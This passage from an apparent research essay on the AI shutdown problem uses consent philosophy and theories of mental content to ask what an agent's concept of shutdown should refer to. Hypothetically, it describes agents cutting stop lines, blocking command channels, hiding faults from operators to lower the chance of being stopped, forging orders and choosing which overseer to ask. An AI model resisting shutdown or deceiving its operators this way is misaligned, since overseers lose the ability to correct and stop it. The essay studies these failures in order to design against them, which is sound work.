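| Passing wish | Yes | No | No | Briefly | Three members yes, two no |
| Decision | Yes | No | Yes, under duress | Yes, though she reversed it | Yes, if a majority decides |
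| Settled intention | Yes | No | Yes, under duress | No | No single mind holds one |
| End of consent | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | Depends on whose consent counts |
| Instruction | No | No | Yes, though perhaps invalid | No, she cancelled it | Once someone issues it |
| Reflective endorsement | Depends on her reasons | Probably not | Depends on the threat | Unclear | Unclear |

If the concept referred to an operator's passing wish to stop the agent, the agent would halt useful work several times a day. Defining it by what she would endorse on reflection has the opposite problem, because an agent that believes she is mistaken can conclude that on reflection she would let it finish, and so ignore a plain order. Operators need a way to stop an agent when its judgement is faulty, including its judgement of what they would want on reflection.

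The reversed sentence counts against having the concept refer to a single event of deciding. She decided to stop the agent but changed her mind about a second later, and a rule that refers to that event would still halt the agent. The concept gives the right answer if it refers to a settled intention that she has not called off.

If the rule refers to a decision to stop, the agent is free to keep working after its operator has gone home and forgotten it, whereas if the rule refers to consent, the agent may work only while some earlier permission still stands. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person can give or withdraw such permission silently, mostly in relation to sex, surgery and property.

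### Consent as a state of mind

On one view, consent happens entirely in the mind. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, identifies it with waiving one's objection to an act, and treats words and gestures as evidence of the waiver. Heidi Hurd, who also thinks consent is mental, accepts that a person too disabled to communicate at all could still consent, although nobody could ever know.

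Alexander supports the view with an example about property. Jane leaves a lawn mower in her driveway, intending never to claim it again. Jim takes it, believing that it is still hers. On Alexander's account, Jim is culpable for attempted theft because of what he believed, but he is not a thief, because Jane's intention meant that the mower was no longer hers. A decision-based shutdown concept likewise makes shutdown depend on a person's state of mind. An agent that keeps running after a silent decision has missed a shutdown event, even if it had no way of knowing about the decision.

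Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, replies with an example. Harriet learns that she left her scarf at Ian's party, decides that it isn't worth fetching, and tells nobody. Later she changes her mind and asks for it back. She seems entitled to claim it as hers, but she would not be if her silent decision had already ended her ownership. Dougherty concludes that people stay free to change their minds until they indicate what they have decided.

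An operator has the same interest in being able to think privately about stopping an agent. But the scarf example is persuasive because abandonment is final. An operator's settled intention counts only while she holds it, so she can drop it freely. The example is therefore an objection to treating a silent decision as irrevocable, which a shutdown rule doesn't need to do.

### Consent as an act

Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, argues that nobody can consent in the mind alone. Suppose someone tells a friend who is holding an umbrella that the rain has stopped. The friend now has a reason to put it down, but only because she already preferred not to carry an open umbrella in dry weather. Someone who gives an order, by contrast, intends to give the listener a new reason, and intends that reason to arise from the listener's recognising this intention. Manson thinks consent changes people's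 reasons in the same way as an order, so it requires an act that is meant to be recognised.

An operator can likewise say "the server room is flooding", which may give the agent a reason to stop because of its other goals, or she can say "stop". Manson also notes that withdrawing consent resembles giving a command, since it puts the other person under an obligation. So an operator who withdraws her consent to the agent's continuing in effect issues an instruction, which makes two of the six candidates nearly the same.

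Manson's most useful example for shutdown is a surgeon who receives a signed consent form and replies that she will take this information into account when deciding whether she may operate. The reply is odd because the patient's signature was supposed to settle that question. An agent that treats "stop" only as evidence about the operator's hidden decision behaves like this surgeon, and may conclude that the operator didn't mean it.

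Some philosophers require both a state of mind and its expression, but disagree about whether the other person must understand the message. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, objects that if understanding were necessary, a spam filter could defeat someone's attempt to lend a bicycle. Dougherty describes Victor Tadros's alternative view that an attempt to communicate is enough. If a shutdown order existed only once the agent had understood it, the agent could prevent orders by cutting its communication line. If an attempt is enough, an operator who presses a broken button has given the order.

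The two-part view also gives opposite results depending on how designers phrase the rule. If *permission to continue* requires both willingness and expression, losing either one ends it, so a silent change of heart is enough. If *an order to stop* requires both, the agent is free to carry on when the person is interrupted before finishing the order.

Renzo proposes a different second condition for full consent. The consenter must have the right state of mind, and the recipient must be sensitive to it. Without that sensitivity the consent is defective, and the recipient may owe an apology or an explanation. An agent might cut its stop line while its operator happens to be content for it to run. It would not have disobeyed any decision, but it would have kept running whatever she had decided. Renzo's condition captures this fault, which a rule that only compares the agent's behaviour with her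 state of mind would miss.

Keiser (2022) argues in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* that sometimes a person's attitude makes an act permissible and sometimes her behaviour does, for separate reasons, so consent is not a single thing. Dougherty suggests that the law could similarly define two offences, with a heavier sentence for acting against someone's will than for acting without expressed consent. Designers could likewise penalise an agent heavily for continuing to run despite a settled intention to shut it down, and less heavily for ignoring an instruction that had no such intention behind it.

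### The argument that the utterance is enough

Manson still requires the speaker to intend the change, so on this account a colonel who unwittingly sends a prepared message reading "attack now" has not given an order. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, argues that communication can be sufficient without any intention behind it. This argument is the strongest case for the communicative view.

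The argument starts from the purpose of consent. Arnold wants an elective operation, and Beth is willing to perform it but doesn't want to risk wronging him. If valid consent depends on Arnold's inner state, nothing he says or signs can assure her that she has permission, since he could be insincere. She may reasonably refuse, and he then loses the operation that consent was supposed to make possible. So for consent to serve its purpose, Beth must be able to tell whether she has it. Promises already work this way, because an insincere promise still binds the person who made it.

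Bolinger limits which behaviour can count as consent. People in the community must generally know what the behaviour communicates, and anyone must be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. The context must not undermine the message, as an announcement that "this is only a test" stops a siren from warning of a tornado. These conditions rule out a joke, or a sentence that the speaker takes back halfway through, without anyone having to read her mind.

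Treating the instruction itself as the shutdown event suits an agent in some ways, because the agent can detect an instruction and auditors can check afterwards whether it obeyed. The agent also cannot excuse disobedience by guessing that the operator was insincere.

But the argument protects Beth, who bears the risk of doing wrong, whereas a shutdown rule exists to give operators control. It also doesn't establish an utterance-only rule, because Bolinger argues that communication is sufficient for consent and stays neutral on whether a state of mind could also be sufficient. An operator who has decided on shutdown, but whose phone rings before she can say "stop", may therefore already have done enough for the rule to apply.

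Even so, a concept that refers to an utterance doesn't make the same mistake as one that refers to a signal. Bolinger describes a doctor who receives a consent form that seems to bear a patient's signature, from a nurse who says he saw the patient sign, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never signed. The doctor has excellent evidence of a signature and is blameless, but she still wrongs the patient if she operates, because there was no signature. Likewise, a pulse from a short circuit is not an instruction, however convincing it is. An utterance is something a person does, and the agent's inputs can misrepresent it.

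### Conditions of validity

The remaining faults of an utterance-based concept seem at first to come from missing conditions. In *Forms and conditions*, Simmons (1998) requires binding consent to be voluntary, which rules out coercion, undue influence and exploitation. Manson gives the example of a woman who nods and offers her hand to be kissed, once freely, once under threat of death, and once because the man is impersonating her lover. The nod is the same each time, but it gives permission only in the first case. If designers require a stop instruction to be sincere, informed, uncoerced and from the right person, they exclude jokes, threats and strangers with altered display names.

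Sincerity and freedom from pressure are facts about the operator's mind and situation, so the agent has to infer them. Requiring them therefore partly removes the advantage of using an utterance, which is that the agent can observe it. Each condition also gives the agent a reason to refuse. An agent that wants to finish its task could conclude that the operator was not fully informed, which would nearly always be true.

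The conditions can be stricter for permission to continue than for orders to stop. Bolinger requires people to seek better evidence when an error would do serious harm, mainly to someone else. For a parcel-sorting robot, a mistaken halt wastes an hour's work, while a mistaken continuation may injure someone. The robot should stop even if a thief forced the operator to give the order, but it should not resume merely because a thief made her say "carry on". An agent that runs a hospital ventilator would need the opposite arrangement.

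Designers can also adopt such a policy without settling what consent is. *Why communication is needed for consent* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) points out that if consent is a state of mind, university rules that require clear communication demand more than morality does, and are a highly cautious policy. Similarly, an agent's concept of shutdown could refer to the operator's intention, while a separate rule requires the agent to obey any clear instruction to stop.

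Committees are a harder case for the mental view. Manson's account covers only individuals, and a committee that has voted 3–2 has no single state of mind. Its rules determine how votes become a decision, so a public procedure constitutes the decision. An agent that serves a committee needs to know those rules, including who may speak for the committee between meetings, because otherwise it can choose which member to listen to.

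### Agents that persuade their operators

So far the operator has made up her own mind, but an agent that talks to her can influence her decision. Proposed definitions of the shutdown problem differ in how they treat this influence. Thornley's conditions are that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad speaks of requests instead of presses and limits the conditions to specified circumstances. Thorstad also keeps the ban on preventing requests but drops the ban on causing them, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

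Suppose an agent notices errors in its work and tells the operator so that she will shut it down. This violates Thornley's condition, even though the warning is true and she would want to hear it. The agent would meet the condition if it reported errors routinely, without trying to get her to press the shutdown button. Thorstad's version allows the deliberate warning, but it would also allow the agent to frighten her with invented errors.

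If the agent instead argues against being stopped, even honestly, it is trying to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, which breaks Thornley's condition. It breaks Thorstad's version only in the specified circumstances. Since Thorstad's main concern is catastrophe, those are cases where the agent's actions would lead to one. His version therefore allows the agent to talk its operator out of stopping it in ordinary work.

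Neither formulation distinguishes honest advice from manipulation. Soares and colleagues separately require that the agent not manipulate or deceive its programmers, but Thorstad sets this requirement aside as outside the paper's scope. The requirement matters more when the concept refers to a decision, because the agent then has no reason to forge a signal but can still gain by influencing the decision.

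For example, suppose finishing the task is worth 12, stopping after a decision is worth 10, and the operator will decide to stop the agent with probability 0.3 if it reports all its faults. A decision-based agent that reports them all expects 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 = 11.4. If it can lower that probability to 0.1 by leaving one fault out of its report, it expects 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.8. It can do this without touching the line, and it will still obey any decision she makes. If stopping were worth more than finishing, it would gain by exaggerating its faults instead.

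Thorstad argues that a request to stop can change an agent's preferences, because it is credible evidence that continuing may be disastrous. This gives some protection only if the agent hasn't shaped the evidence. When the agent has hidden a fault, the operator's silence is weak evidence that continuing is safe.

### Learning that the agent cannot influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study the general problem of an agent that learns its goal while acting on it. In their main example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker yields a reward of 10 and being a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right,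 the child asks her, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. An agent with a divided committee could choose which member to ask in the same way.

A learning process, like an event, is "unriggable" if the agent's policy makes no difference to what it can expect, which here is the reward function it will learn. Armstrong and colleagues call a process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change:

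P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is the complete history of actions and observations, μ is a possible environment, and the sum runs over all environments. The agent's actions affect h, and therefore what it learns about μ, but they don't affect P(R | μ), which links each environment to the right reward function.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still exploit some unriggable processes. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier. Similarly, an agent could leave the overall chance of a stop decision at 0.3 while arranging for the decision to come on days when it has little left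 to do.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process matches some uninfluenceable one in expectation. The matching process may use strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent learns what anyone intended.

The example was also tested in a small grid where each step reduces the agent's return by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learning agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, it treated each career as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the banker's money, expecting a return of 4.9. Its return by the correct standard was −0.1. An agent that expects bad news from its operators would have a similar reason to avoid asking them.

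### What the operator would have decided

Their repair ties the reward to what someone would say in a hypothetical situation. An agent that must maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. But if it must maximise the reward that someone *would have written* if nobody had turned the agent on, a message it writes itself is no evidence of the right answer. In the grid, the hypothetical was what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The repaired agent knew that she would say "doctor", so it went directly to the doctor's square and earned 0.9.

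Everitt and colleagues define the method for reward functions that users can update. Designers choose a safe default policy, which is fixed in advance and meant to have little influence on the users. The agent predicts how users would have updated its reward function under that policy, and uses the predicted function to score what happens in the real world:

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ)

Sₜ is the actual state at time t, and Θ̃ₜ describes the reward function as it would have been under the default policy. In one grid world, an agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds, and a user corrects it if the agent visits. The default policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts the correction and collects diamonds.

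Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only instrumental goal regarding the real reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one (Claim 5). To predict the hypothetical function, the agent also needs to learn how users update the reward function, and the same causes must operate in the real and hypothetical worlds.

For shutdown, the event would be that the operator would have decided to stop the agent had it followed the default. Suppose the default is to do the same work and report every fault. In the example where finishing is worth 12, hiding a fault no longer pays. The operator would still have decided to stop the agent with probability 0.3, but the agent would learn of only a third of those decisions. Its expected score falls from 11.4 to

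0.7 × 12 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 9.4

The drawback, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that their agent may disregard an actual update that users would not have made under the default. With shutdown, the agent could often ignore real decisions, because operators usually stop an agent in response to something it has done. Suppose the default is to sit idle, and the agent spills acid on the floor. The operator shouts "stop", but she would have had no reason to stop an idle machine, so under the agent's concept no shutdown event has occurred. If faults in the agent's work account for 0.25 of the 0.3 probability of a decision, the agent would ignore five out of six real decisions.

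Designers could start the default later, for example by asking what the operator would have decided if the agent had reported the spill plainly and then waited. The actual and default worlds would then share the spill, but also anything the agent did beforehand to win her trust or make itself hard to replace. Designers could also count a shutdown event whenever the operator either has decided to stop the agent or would have done so under the default. This rule includes every actual decision, and the agent can't avoid a hypothetical one by persuading her not to stop it. The agent could still provoke her into stopping it, which Thorstad's conditions permit and Thornley's forbid.

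Everitt and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which the agent plans as though its present learning process will stay in place. It then has no reason to stop users from changing that process. If the hypothetical decisions prove misleading, operators can switch the agent to following their actual orders. But the agent must recognise the order to switch, and its concept of that order can attach to a signal just as its concept of shutdown can.

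Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They add that if an agent learns by "asking a parent", someone has to define "asking" and "parent". A hypothetical decision likewise needs a definition of "decide". If the definition refers to the reading that would have appeared on the stop line under the default, the agent gains nothing by cutting the real line, because cutting it doesn't change the hypothetical reading. But if rats have gnawed through the line in both the real and the default case, no reading appears in either, and the agent has no reason to repair the line or to stop.

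## What could make the concept refer to the decision behind the signal

A frog flicks out its tongue when a fly passes. The brain state that occurs whenever a fly is near also occurs whenever a small dark image crosses the frog's retina and whenever a certain signal travels up its optic nerve. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about what makes such a state about the fly and not about the image or the nerve signal, a question they call the problem of distal content, or the distality problem. A shutdown concept raises the same problem, with the operator's decision in place of the fly and the pulse on the stop line in place of the nerve signal.

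The simplest answer is that a state is about whatever causes it, but this doesn't pick out one thing, because a state has a chain of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees a dog. Both the dog and the pattern it projects onto the retina cause the person's thought. Restricting the answer to normal conditions doesn't help, because both causes are still present in good light and at close range. Likewise, when a stop line works normally, both a decision and a pulse precede every reading.

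Philosophers develop theories to explain what thoughts in general are about. Designers of a shutdown rule need to know what an agent built to satisfy each theory would do when its line broke, or when it could break the line itself. Even if a theory implied that an agent's concept meant the decision, the agent would still have a reason to cut the line if its score depended on the pulse.

### Several routes to one object

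Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains a difficulty he found with this idea. Some ocean bacteria need to avoid oxygen, and carry tiny magnets that lead them down towards sediment with little of it. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. One could say that the magnets misrepresented where the oxygen was, or that their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, which they did correctly.

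If the bacteria also had a light sensor, their inner state might represent "little oxygen", but it might equally represent "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same object, so that no fixed list of nearer stimuli could replace the object as what the state represents. An older edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article reports Barry Loewer's objection that the list is complete once the creature dies, because it can learn nothing more. Loewer considered whether Dretske could also count ways that the creature might have learned, but was unsure that this would work.

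An agent that accepts a button, a voice command and a typed message could similarly have the concept "a pulse, a spoken order or a typed one". If it can also learn that a note taped to its casing means stop, no list written in advance covers its concept, and operators can reach it in ways nobody planned. But the list is finite at any given moment, so an agent whose concept is just the current list can prevent shutdown by blocking everything on it. Extra routes make tampering harder but don't remove the agent's reason to do it.

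### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor looked for a one-way dependence among a thought's causes. A fox in poor light can trigger someone's thought of a dog, but only because dogs trigger that thought and the fox looks like one. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped. Fodor concluded that the thought is about dogs because its other causes depend on dogs in this one-way fashion. The dependence has to hold at a single moment. Otherwise, the theory would wrongly count the salivation of Pavlov's dog as a thought about food, since the bell triggers it only because food did first.

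This works less well for causes on the same chain. Fodor considered a simplified case in which dogs trigger the thought through one visual pattern. If the pattern stopped triggering the thought, dogs would stop triggering it too. But if dogs changed their appearance, the old pattern would still trigger it. Dogs need the pattern to trigger the thought, but not the reverse, so the thought should be about the pattern. Real dogs have many looks, sounds and smells, so they can trigger the thought without any given pattern, and each pattern can trigger it without a dog. No single cause is then fundamental and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Fodor's conditions would give the thought no meaning at all.

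A single stop line is almost exactly the simplified case, so on Fodor's account the agent's concept would refer to the pulse, or to nothing if the designers added a microphone.

Designers could try to reverse the dependence by building an agent that responds to a pulse only while it believes that operators' decisions cause the pulses, and that ignores the line once it learns that engineers are using it for tests. Pulses would then trigger the concept only because decisions do. As an explanation of where meaning comes from, this would be circular, since the agent must already have beliefs about decisions. Critics accuse Fodor of a similar circularity. It matters less to designers, who don't have to explain where meaning comes from, but they still need to make sure that the agent's beliefs are about decisions.

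### What the state is for

Ruth Millikan begins with the part of an organism that uses a state, which she calls the state's consumer. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, and its function is to feed the frog. This mechanism fed the frog's ancestors when the state coincided with the presence of food, so the state means that food is present. It can't mean that a retinal image is present, because a retinal image doesn't feed the frog.

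Karen Neander's account of what a state represents starts with the part of the animal that produces it. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things but can't detect whether they are nutritious, so she concludes that the state means that something small, dark and moving is there. To rule out the retinal image as what the state represents, she adds that evolution favoured frogs that responded to the image because this was a means of responding to the moving thing, and not the other way round.

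Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's account with an imaginary species, the kimu. Thanks to a mutation, kimu enjoy the sight of red, and each morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. The mutation spread only because this keeps them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account, the state that red produces in a kimu means "no snorf here". But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Neander's account avoids it because kimu do respond to red, but some critics doubt that her extra condition fits her basic idea, and Peter Schulte argues that it gives the wrong answer in some cases, possibly including smell.

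A stop line has a function too, because its designers wanted the agent to respond to the pulse as a means of responding to the operator. By Neander's condition, the concept should therefore refer to a cause of the pulse, which moves the reference toward the operator's decision.

It is hard to say how far back from the signal to trace the concept's meaning. Operators often halt an agent because it is doing damage, and the designers may have wanted it to respond to decisions as a means of responding to damage. "Shutdown" would then mean that the agent is doing damage, and an agent confident that it was doing none could disregard a plain order. This is the kimu problem again, with the meaning too far upstream. If the designers wanted operators to be able to stop the agent without giving reasons, the concept refers to the decision, because responding to the decision was itself the designers'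 purpose.

If an agent learned its concept through training, the concept's function is unclear. Training selects for whatever fits the labels, which tends to be the signal. The function could be to track decisions, because the designers chose the labels for that purpose, or to match the labels, because training selected for that. A concept that the agent rebuilt yesterday has hardly any history of its own. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that lightning creates by chance. On the standard theories of function, none of Swampman's brain states is about anything, because nothing selected them. A rebuilt shutdown concept has a stronger claim to a function if the agent rebuilt it to do the old concept's job, but the agent then needs to know what that job was.

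### Quine, Davidson and a second observer

W. V. O. Quine came close to accepting that language is about the nearer stimulus. *Between the Proximal and the Distal* (Vilardo, 2025) explains that he denied that meanings exist as something between words and objects, and tied the meaning of sentences to the sensory stimuli that condition their use. Davidson defended a distal view, on which the objects and events that people respond to in common determine what they mean. He argued against Quine that if sensory impressions determined meaning, a linguist could interpret a speaker's sentences correctly and still find the speaker massively mistaken about the world (Greimann, 2005).

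Suppose an agent's stop line has only ever carried random noise. An interpreter who compared only the readings would translate the agent's report as "the operators have stopped me" and find it false nearly every time. On Davidson's view, the interpreter should consider what usually causes the report and conclude that it is about noise.

But light reaching the eye is also a usual cause of what people say. Davidson chose between the causes by triangulation, which needs a second observer. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, explains it with a Robinson Crusoe who has always lived alone and says "banana" when he sees one. The banana and the light reaching his eyes both cause him to say it. Then Friday arrives and responds to the banana too. The light reaching each man's eyes causes only his own response, but the banana causes both. Davidson concluded that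 Robinson's word refers to this common cause.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, replies that two observers always share many causes. If two people watch the news and exclaim at the same moment, they are responding to the light from the screen, but also to the electron beam behind it, the broadcast signal, the events in the studio and the events being reported. Watching together every evening doesn't single out one of these causes, because the whole chain repeats each time.

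The same happens if a safety officer and an agent both learn to recognise stop orders. The two chains meet at the operator if the officer watches the operator while the agent reads the line, but they already meet at the lamp if both watch a lamp on a control panel.

Davidson admitted that people also rely on what they find similar. They naturally group cows together, so they assume that someone else is responding to cows. Ludwig objects that this brings in facts about human psychology, and that other thinkers need not, in principle, find the same things similar. An agent might find it natural to group deliberate presses with short circuits, since both produce the same pulse.

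Davidson also thought that only communication could give a creature the idea of being wrong. Ludwig and Montminy both disagree. In Ludwig's example, someone thinks he sees a man on a hillside, walks closer and finds a withered tree. A single observer can discover the mistake by looking twice. So an agent doesn't need a second observer to discover that a pulse was false. It can find out when the operator comes in and asks why it stopped.

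Montminy argues that triangulation fails for another reason. Suppose "banana" refers to stimulation that comes from a banana and is of a kind bananas are disposed to produce. Such stimulation exists exactly when a banana does, even if the banana is behind a wall, because the banana could still produce effects that someone might detect. If the rest of Robinson's vocabulary is reinterpreted to match, every sentence stays true or false in the same circumstances. Nothing Robinson and Friday say or do can then rule out this reading. Montminy doesn't think this prevents them from having thoughts.

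The concept "a pulse of the kind that a decision is disposed to produce, and that comes from one" would not cause trouble for shutdown either. A forged pulse does not count, because it doesn't come from a decision. If the line is cut, a decision still counts, because it would produce a pulse through a working line. An agent with this concept gets the same score in every situation as an agent whose concept is the decision itself, so it has the same reasons to leave the line alone.

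Montminy contrasts this reading with another, on which "banana" means any stimulation that would make Robinson say "banana". Robinson would then always be right, even when he called a plastic banana a "banana". A shutdown concept of that kind, "whatever makes me register a stop", rewards tampering. Designers therefore don't have to settle what the concept refers to in every sense, as philosophers have tried to do. They only need it to be true in the right cases, including those where someone has tampered with the line.

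### Gliders and the latest common cause

Ludwig's objection was that two observers share too many causes. A natural response is to choose the latest shared cause, just before the two causal chains separate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to make this idea precise enough to apply to the inside of a trained model. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through it in a simple artificial world.

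The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes at every timestep by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square right and one square down every four steps unless something is in its way. Some hypothetical scientists know none of this and have only two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor reports whether its own cell is alive.

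Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the two were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps (0.1% of 0.1%). The scientists find this pattern on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. They guess that an object, which they call a glider, travels from A to B. They then train a model that predicts the readings well, and want to find the glider inside the model.

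ARC proposes to look for the reason the model produces the correlation. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. A crude argument treats every cell as independent and tracks only the proportion of live cells, estimated at 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. This argument implies no connection between A and B. A better argument adds that the five cells of a glider appear by chance with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, and that the glider will probably meet nothing on its way. It implies that the pattern appears on about 0.004% of timesteps, which is less than half the observed rate but 40 times the rate expected by chance.

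The argument also gives a test for new cases. A glider caused the pattern if the five cells appeared and nothing got in the way. Otherwise, the pattern was a coincidence or had some other cause.

Several mechanisms may contribute to the correlation. In ARC's example, another small pattern, called an acorn, occasionally expands and triggers both sensors. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation, and the scientists accept any explanation that covers at least 99.9% of it. An explanation that leaves out acorns is then acceptable. The test flags a new case as possibly not a glider if any acceptable explanation fails to cover it, so it flags acorns. ARC originally hoped to use only the simplest explanation, but came to think this would not always work.

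The test also flags some real gliders, such as those from a glider gun, a pattern that fires one glider after another. The explanation drawn from past cases includes the claim that gliders form by chance at the start, which is false of a glider from a gun. The test therefore detects anything unusual, although the scientists wanted it to detect gliders.

The latest common cause of the two firings is the glider. The gun is further upstream, so it should not matter how the glider formed. ARC suggests considering only explanations that cover the correlation in past cases, the fact that A fired in the new case, and the fact that B did. The new case passes if every such explanation also accounts for the connection between the two firings. A case where the glider came from a gun should pass. If one glider hits A and a different one hits B, each firing has its own explanation, so the case fails.

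ARC was unsure whether this would work. A correlation is normally a property of many cases, and it isn't clear what it means to explain one in a single case. It is also too easy to make any new case look anomalous, because every case has some feature that was rare in the past, such as an unusual combination of live cells somewhere else on the grid. An explanation restricted to cases without that feature would still cover nearly all of the past correlation, but not the new case. ARC hoped to exclude such explanations because the restriction plays no part in the reasoning, but had only sketched how to do so.

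### A button and a spoken order

For shutdown, the two sensors could be a button and a microphone. A button pulse and a spoken "stop" arrive within seconds of each other far more often than they would by chance. Their latest common cause depends on how the operator gives the order.

| How the two orders arise | Latest common cause | A case that it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator speaks and presses the button herself | Her resolve to act now | She has decided, but a phone call comes before she starts to act |
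| She says "stop", and a colleague who hears her presses the button | Her utterance | She was joking |
| A committee votes, and she acts on what she takes the result to be | Her belief about the vote | She misread the minutes |
| The button and the microphone both run through one console in a control room | The console's output | A fault in the console sends both orders |

In the first case, the latest common cause is close to the decision, though it may come hours after she made up her mind. In the last case, the latest common cause is only another signal.

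An agent could detect the shared console from its records. Suppose the console is down 2% of the time when the operator gives an order, and that otherwise each channel fails independently 1% of the time. Each channel then misses about 3% of orders. If the failures were independent, both channels would miss the same order about 0.09% of the time. Because they share the console, this happens about 2% of the time, some 23 times as often. The operator's decision therefore doesn't explain the whole connection between the channels, and an agent looking for their latest common cause would identify the console as that cause. To avoid this, designers should make sure that the channels don't share wiring, a power supply, software or anything else after the operator.

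The glider gun also has a counterpart here. Suppose every past shutdown was for maintenance, and the operator now orders one because someone has broken into the building. If the agent's explanation of past orders includes the maintenance schedule, the new order will look anomalous to the agent. Operators most need an agent to obey in new situations, so a test that rejects orders with unfamiliar reasons would be dangerous. Looking for the latest common cause should help, because it leaves out the reasons for the decision.

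An agent that can act on both channels could play a recording of the operator's voice and send a pulse at the same time. The latest common cause of the two orders would then be the agent's action. The agent can explain nearly all past pairs without mentioning such forgeries, so the forged pair fails the test. ARC similarly concludes that an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, because its colour, shape and flavour occur together for an unusual reason. By the same reasoning, the agent could not create a shutdown event by simulating an operator who gives convenient orders.

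The glider test doesn't prevent the agent from cutting both channels, because it applies only to pairs of firings that have occurred. ARC's test for strawberries likewise requires someone to make the usual observations. If the agent has cut both channels, neither order arrives and there is nothing to test. An agent that counts only pairs of orders with the right cause as shutdowns would therefore conclude that no shutdown event had occurred. Like the signal-based agent in the earlier example, it would cut both channels for a tiny gain.

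The remedy is to use the two channels only to identify the cause. The agent would search its record for whatever normally produces both orders, and its rule would refer to that cause whether or not the orders arrive. This resembles Montminy's banana behind a wall, which counts as present although nobody can see it. Cutting the channels would leave the agent ignorant of shutdown events without preventing them. But the agent can apply such a rule only if its world model represents the cause separately from its effects.

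### The pointers problem

The operators use the word "decision" to refer to something in their own model of the world, and the agent's model is different. Alignment researchers call the general difficulty the pointers problem. People mostly value things they infer rather than perceive directly, such as whether a friend who has moved abroad is happy. The friend's happiness is a variable in their world model, and they want her to be happy, not just to believe that she is. An agent that wants to help them has to find the corresponding variable in its own model, and there may not be one. For example, some people care about the comfort of their ancestors' spirits, which an accurate model might not contain. If the agent adopts their model, it takes on their mistakes, and if it keeps its own, their values may not apply to anything in it.

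For shutdown, the agent's model probably contains something that plays the role of a decision. The problem is to guarantee a match and to find it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, described earlier, guarantees that one agent's hidden variable is a function of another's if the first agent's variable accounts for the whole connection between two observables and either observable alone reveals it.

No weaker condition gives Alice the guarantee if she doesn't know which hidden variable Bob uses. Bob's variable only has to account for the connection between the two observables, so he could use the first observable itself. Alice's variable must then be a function of the first observable alone. Bob could also use the second, so Alice's variable must be a function of that one alone as well.

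The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether each batch was mostly heads or mostly tails. The two batches nearly always agree, and knowing the majority in one leaves on average about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority.

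The guarantee has other assumptions that an ontological shift can break. Alice (here, the agent with its old model) and Bob (the agent with its new one) must make the same predictions about the two observables and agree on how to divide the world into those observables. If the agent has just learned about short circuits and recorded voices, its new model may predict a different relation between pulses and spoken orders, in which case the theorem no longer applies. A suitable variable may also not exist. An exact one exists only if some fact can be learned with certainty from either observable alone, and the observables are independent once that fact is known.

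Designers can choose observables that favour the decision, for example by comparing observations from different times. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which part of the state persists for a long time while the rest is scrambled, and they expect the persistent part to be the right kind of variable. An operator who has decided to stop the agent will keep trying for several minutes, while individual pulses come and go. Her decision therefore connects her early attempts with her later ones better than any single pulse does.

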